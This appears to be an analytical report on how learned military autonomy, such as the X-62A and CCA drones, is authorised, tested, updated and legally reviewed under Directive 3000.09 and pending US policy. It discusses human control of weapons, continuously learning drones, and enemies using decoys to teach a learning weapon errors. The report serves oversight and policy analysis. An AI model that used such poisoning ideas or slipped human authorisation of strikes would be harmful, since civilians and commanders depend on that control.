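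The switch does not show that one program can change missions, and no public test has shown a learned policy moving from one kind of mission to another without retraining. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, the X-62A does not cover missions beyond air-to-air combat or integrate real-world sensors or uncooperative adversaries. A policy trained on the position and speed of one opposing aircraft has no input for a ground radar and was never rewarded for looking for one.

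Developers can avoid some retraining by preparing several policies in advance. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes a finalist whose software chose among policies specialised for different parts of a fight. Husain and Porter suggested uploading a different controller for each type of mission. Both methods work only for missions that developers have already trained a policy for.

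A person can also supply the new mission. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* describes a flight of more than four hours in which an operator on the ground sent mission-level commands to the YFQ-42A drone. If the drone can already fly to an area and circle there, an operator can send it to scout a road in the morning and act as a decoy in the afternoon. It is unclear how much of the drones' mission software consists of learned policies.

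### Who authorises a shot

The weapons in the ACE dogfights were simulated, so nobody had to authorise a real shot. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft, however, have fired real missiles. Anduril's drone fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile in the summer of 2026, and the YFQ-42A fired one in November at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* (Stassis, 2026).

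An operator probably authorised the November shot. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons*, quotes an Air Force statement that earlier flights were used to check that "operator commands were executed precisely by the platform". The statement is evidence that humans controlled the tests, but it does not establish who will approve each shot in a war.

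That person may be a pilot in a nearby fighter. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that an F-22 took tactical control of a YFQ-44A in flight in October. A pilot flying a fighter while supervising drones may have only seconds for each approval, and may know little about the target beyond what the drone reports. If the link fails, the safest standing order would be to hold fire, although the drone would then fail to attack some real enemies.

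On the X-62A, software did the second-by-second flying, and people chose the rules, planned the fights and could switch the agent off. With the new drones, operators still set the mission and probably authorise each shot. Staff can change a minimum distance in minutes if developers have made it an input or put it in a filter, but they should then test the new value in simulated fights. A new kind of mission, or a rule the agent has no input for, requires retraining or different software. On the X-62A, which flew with two safety pilots on board, retraining took as little as a night, but a new type of agent took up to six months.

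## Testing and approving a system after it has been changed

Engineers can now retrain some military software faster than officials can approve the result. The US Navy reports updating its mine-hunting drones within days, and the X-62A's engineers retrained its agents daily. In May 2025, lawyers and technical experts at a symposium discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks as military targets, and engineers write a software update. Colonel Andrew McKee, a senior US Army lawyer in Europe, and Christina Colclough, who teaches law at West Point, discuss this scenario in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. They think troops will sometimes need such updates within hours, and ask at what point an update requires a new legal review.

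### Tanks and silage heaps

Suppose the weapon is a drone that searches for tanks by itself. Its model was trained on pictures of bare tanks, and tyres placed on the tanks hide the outline it relies on. Engineers collect a few hundred pictures of tanks with tyres and retrain the model overnight, and by morning it finds tanks again.

The model may also have learned that tyres are a sign of a tank. Farmers often lay old tyres over silage heaps to hold down the plastic sheeting, so from the air a heap is a long, low shape covered in tyres. If the engineers had no pictures of silage heaps, the retraining did not teach the model to ignore such heaps. The update would still pass a test that used only tanks.

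Testers therefore need many pictures of whatever the updated model might newly confuse with a target. If the model makes no mistakes on 300 farm scenes, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 100. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 scenes without a mistake. A computer can process 3,000 stored images in minutes, but someone must collect them first. An army that had collected enough farm scenes in peacetime could test the tyre update the same day.

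### When an update makes a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. The United States is not a party, but it reviewed weapons before the protocol existed and still does under its own rules. One Pentagon directive requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon, which, read literally, includes the tyre update. A narrower Army regulation requires a new review when soldiers change a fielded system in a way that substantially alters its intended use or anticipated effects.

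The update does not change the drone's intended use, which is still to hunt tanks. The drone's effects will have changed a great deal if it now attacks farmyards, but the Army will not know whether it does until testers have checked. The lawyers therefore need the test results before they can decide whether the update requires a review.

Reviewers assess whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. A drone that occasionally mistakes a silage heap for a tank would probably pass all three tests, before and after the update. Reviewers can also recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement for the weapon. Those recommendations would be the useful part of the review in this case, because reviewers could advise against using the drone near farms until engineers have tested it in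 that setting.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials under Directive 3000.09, the department's main policy on them. Paul Scharre of CNAS led the group that drafted the first version in 2012. The second took effect in January 2023, and *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) reproduces it with comments. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and two of them plus a different third official must approve it again before troops receive it.

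A modified weapon has to go through both approvals again if any of five things "substantially differ" from what the officials approved before, so that the weapon falls outside the scope of that approval:

- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments it will operate in
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures the enemy is expected to use.

Scharre calls this addition "particularly consequential", because the 2012 version gave no such guidance on which modifications count.

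The tyre update involves the first and last items. Whether it needs new approval depends on how the officials originally described the weapon. If they approved a drone for use against tanks with camouflage, cages and other attachments, the tyres are within scope, but if they had only bare tanks in mind, the update might have to go back to four senior officials.

After a weapon's first operational tests, its developers must check that each further change, even a small one, has not weakened critical safety features, using simulation where they can. A new operating state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require retesting the whole system. A Patriot battery's shootdown of an F/A-18 in 2003 supports this rule, because the danger came from how two settings combined.

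Under the directive, quick updates are also a safety measure. Before fielding, developers must demonstrate that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and someone must monitor its surroundings and the data it receives for changes. A good monitoring team might notice a change such as the tyres before the drone's operators do.

Many systems are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Ukrainian-style target lock would probably count as semi-autonomous. Supervised systems such as Aegis and Patriot, which defend bases and ships against sudden missile or aircraft attacks, are also exempt. The tank-hunting drone is not, because choosing a type of tank does not count as selecting a target under the directive.

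Maven presumably falls outside the directive because it is software and not itself a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should change to count software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Replacing a model inside such software could then require a new review. The argument has some force, because an error in shared targeting software can affect many more targets than a fault in one type of drone. But a review of Maven's algorithms would not have corrected the old record of the Minab school.

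The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, if any one of four officials asks. An enemy is most likely to start putting tyres on tanks during a war, when nearly every need is urgent, so the waiver could often apply to changes made in response.

### New orders and old tests

A change in the rules of engagement is not among the five changes that require officials to review a weapon again. Before fielding, officials check that troops can use the weapon under rules that are "applicable or reasonably expected to be applicable". New rules require another review only if they also change something like the targets or the environment.

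Suppose testers tried the tank-hunting drone in open country by day, and officials approved it for that.

| New order | Within the tested limits? | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tanks only west of the river | Yes, if the country there is similar | Edit the map and replay old cases |
| Attack tanks only at night | No, although the order is stricter | Night tests, and possibly a new senior review |
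| Attack tanks in towns as well | No | Tests among civilian traffic, and probably a new senior review |
| Attack supply trucks as well | No | Retraining, tests and a new senior review |
| Attack only crews that show hostile intent | No | A person to judge intent before each attack |

The night order moves every attack into conditions in which nobody has tested the drone. A headquarters could easily miss this, because the order permits less than the old one did and a legal adviser may see nothing to object to. At night the drone may depend on a heat camera, and it could mistake a tractor that is warm from working all evening for a target. Legal staff can judge from the order's text whether it is lawful, but they need the test record to know whether the drone can carry it out.

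### Who should review the change

A central office that reviews every change applies the same standard to everyone and gradually learns what goes wrong. McKee and Colclough object that the Army's central office is "a single point of failure" and cannot keep pace with innovation at the front. The enemy needed only an afternoon to tie on the tyres, but an update made in response could take weeks to approve. In a hypothetical case where 20 brigades each submit two updates a week and the office can review ten, 120 updates would be waiting after four weeks, which is 12 weeks' work.

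Delays in approval also lead to deaths. If a brigade faces ten tanks a day and the tyres cut the drone's recognition rate from 90 to 20 percent, the drone misses seven more tanks each day the update waits for approval.

McKee and Colclough propose letting unit lawyers do a first review, with final approval higher up. They also suggest that headquarters review a base system once and that the staff of each theatre of war review modifications to it. They would also set up a faster central board that uses software to pick out urgent cases, and have the Army define "substantial modification" more strictly, including when retraining against new enemy tactics needs a new review.

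A brigade's own lawyer has the advantage of being able to see the silage heaps in person. But she works beside a commander who wants the drones back by evening, and she may not have the training to question an engineer's error rates. Brigades could also end up flying different versions of the system, with nobody comparing their mistakes.

For something like the tyre update, approving a range of changes in advance looks better than either. Officials would approve the drone together with a standing test. The approval would cover an update if the drone still attacked only tanks in open country and flagged no more than an agreed share of a fixed library of civilian scenes. Engineers could run the test in the field, and the brigade's lawyer could check the result that afternoon. An update that failed the test or added a new kind of target would go to the central office.

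This arrangement depends on a carefully written range. Officials under pressure could approve a range as broad as "vehicles in Europe", which hardly any update would fall outside. The library will also lack scenes that nobody thought of, so new ones should be added after each mistake in the field.

The Pentagon has been speeding up approvals in general. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," Hegseth said on 30 September, in a speech reported by The Straits Times in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Two days earlier he had signed a memo on weapons for shooting down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same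 use unless a material change creates new risk. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the Pentagon's announcement, adds that officials should give interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November, so some of these terms may have changed.

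Banning duplicate reviews is sensible, and an interim approval with an end date suits an update that engineers are still testing, but ten days would be far too long for the tyre update. The memo also makes refusing harder than approving, because an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force. That may be tolerable for weapons that shoot at drones, which have nobody on board. For a weapon that attacks vehicles, officials should also have to sign their reasons for approving.

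In October, two officials setting up the Pentagon's new command for autonomous warfare wrote that its systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that exercises and combat performance would decide instead, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat would soon show whether the updated drone finds tanks with tyres on them. Unless somebody went to look, it would take much longer to discover that the drone had mistakenly burnt silage heaps or killed farmers.

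An engineer in a hurry may also have an AI model write part of the update. Since 8 September, Pentagon rules have required a person to review and approve any AI-written change to a safety-critical function, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports. For a large change, that review alone could take longer than the few hours McKee and Colclough have in mind.

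### Weapons that keep learning in use

All these arrangements rely on troops using the same version that passed testing. But a weapon that keeps learning in use changes its model after each flight, or even during one. If 50 drones each learn from their own flights, the brigade has 50 different models by the end of the week, and testing one is a poor guide to how the other 49 will behave.

The drones may also learn the wrong things. If a drone records everything it destroys as a tank, one mistaken attack on a silage heap makes another more likely. An enemy who understood this could put out decoys to teach it more errors.

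Officials could try to approve the way the weapon learns instead of any one model. They would then need evidence that no plausible series of flights could produce a dangerous model, which is far harder to get than evidence about a single model. Directive 3000.09 has no separate rule for weapons that keep learning in use, but it requires tests of any changes to a fielded system, and that requirement would be very hard to meet for a weapon that changes on every flight.

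The safer method is to train the model on the ground, as the Navy does with its mine-hunting drones, and give every drone the same tested version. Updates take some hours or days longer this way, but the brigade knows which model its drones are running.

Small updates can still add up. If each one raises the share of farm scenes that the drone flags by a fifth of a percentage point, no single update looks substantial, but after 20 updates the drone flags four more farm scenes in every hundred. The directive's wording helps because its point of comparison for a modified weapon is the one officials approved, not last week's version. Testers can make that comparison only if somebody has kept the original test images and results.

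Since 2021, the ICRC has urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Weapons that change their own functioning in use are the clearest example. The ICRC would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and would limit the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation. These limits resemble a range approved in advance, and might permit a drone with a fixed model that targets only tanks in uninhabited areas.

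Human Rights Watch, a founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, has called since 2012 for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, proposed a moratorium in 2013. Either measure would keep the drone from flying, which would protect the farm even if officials wrote the range badly or nobody had thought of silage. It would also settle the problem of the urgent waiver. But McKee and Colclough's argument about delay applies fully to both measures. Soldiers facing the tanks would have to manage without the drone, and the enemy might not accept the same restraint.

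The case for stopping is strongest for weapons that keep learning while in use, because nobody has shown how to test them adequately. It is weaker for a fixed model with a narrow task, provided that the army tests each update and withdraws the drone if the update fails.

### Rules under revision in Washington

The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified, but the latest edition available to the public dates from 2018. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June quotes a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter describes current systems as having a human in the loop who initiates actions, and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revised doctrine also says that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". It warns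 against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law and the rules of engagement.

A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two positions are compatible if the official meant today's systems and the chapter describes later ones, but it would still be unclear which decisions count as critical. The official's statement also seems inconsistent with the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot, unless the official does not count their if-then code as AI.

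If the forecast comes true, more weapons will need senior approval, because a drone that selects targets under human supervision usually requires that review, while one whose operator selects each target is exempt. The Pentagon would then have to review more systems, and more updates to them, while it is trying to shorten the process.

The directive is also due for revision. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon had last updated it in January 2023. On 5 June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. According to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". In July, Tan (2026)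 argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The department could have finished a revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

NSPM-11 also affects who can change a system. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* explains that contracts must prevent any company from disabling or materially modifying an AI system. The clause reflects the dispute with Anthropic, but it would also help testers, because a supplier could not replace a model they had approved. However, it could slow an urgent repair if the supplier's engineers had to wait for permission to install it.

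The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the directive into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would make the existing review process a legal requirement, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by rewriting a policy. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also require that operators can supervise and stop a system, and that the system records the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to keep a central register of failures and near misses, which could let a brigade in one country learn about problems with silage heaps from a brigade in another.

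The draft makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that these weapons work against enemies who adapt. The same year, the Pentagon asked Congress to cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress accepted both, the office would have to test more systems, and retest them after each substantial change, with a third of its previous funding.

None of this is law yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that a motion to begin debate on the Senate bill failed on 14 July because it needed 60 votes and received 50, with 46 against. The House passed its version eight days later. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a compromise when Congress returned from its Thanksgiving break. It is unclear whether the provisions on autonomous weapons will survive. If Congress passes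 nothing by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Democratic majorities will start again. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which most of these provisions are based, is in line to chair the Senate committee.
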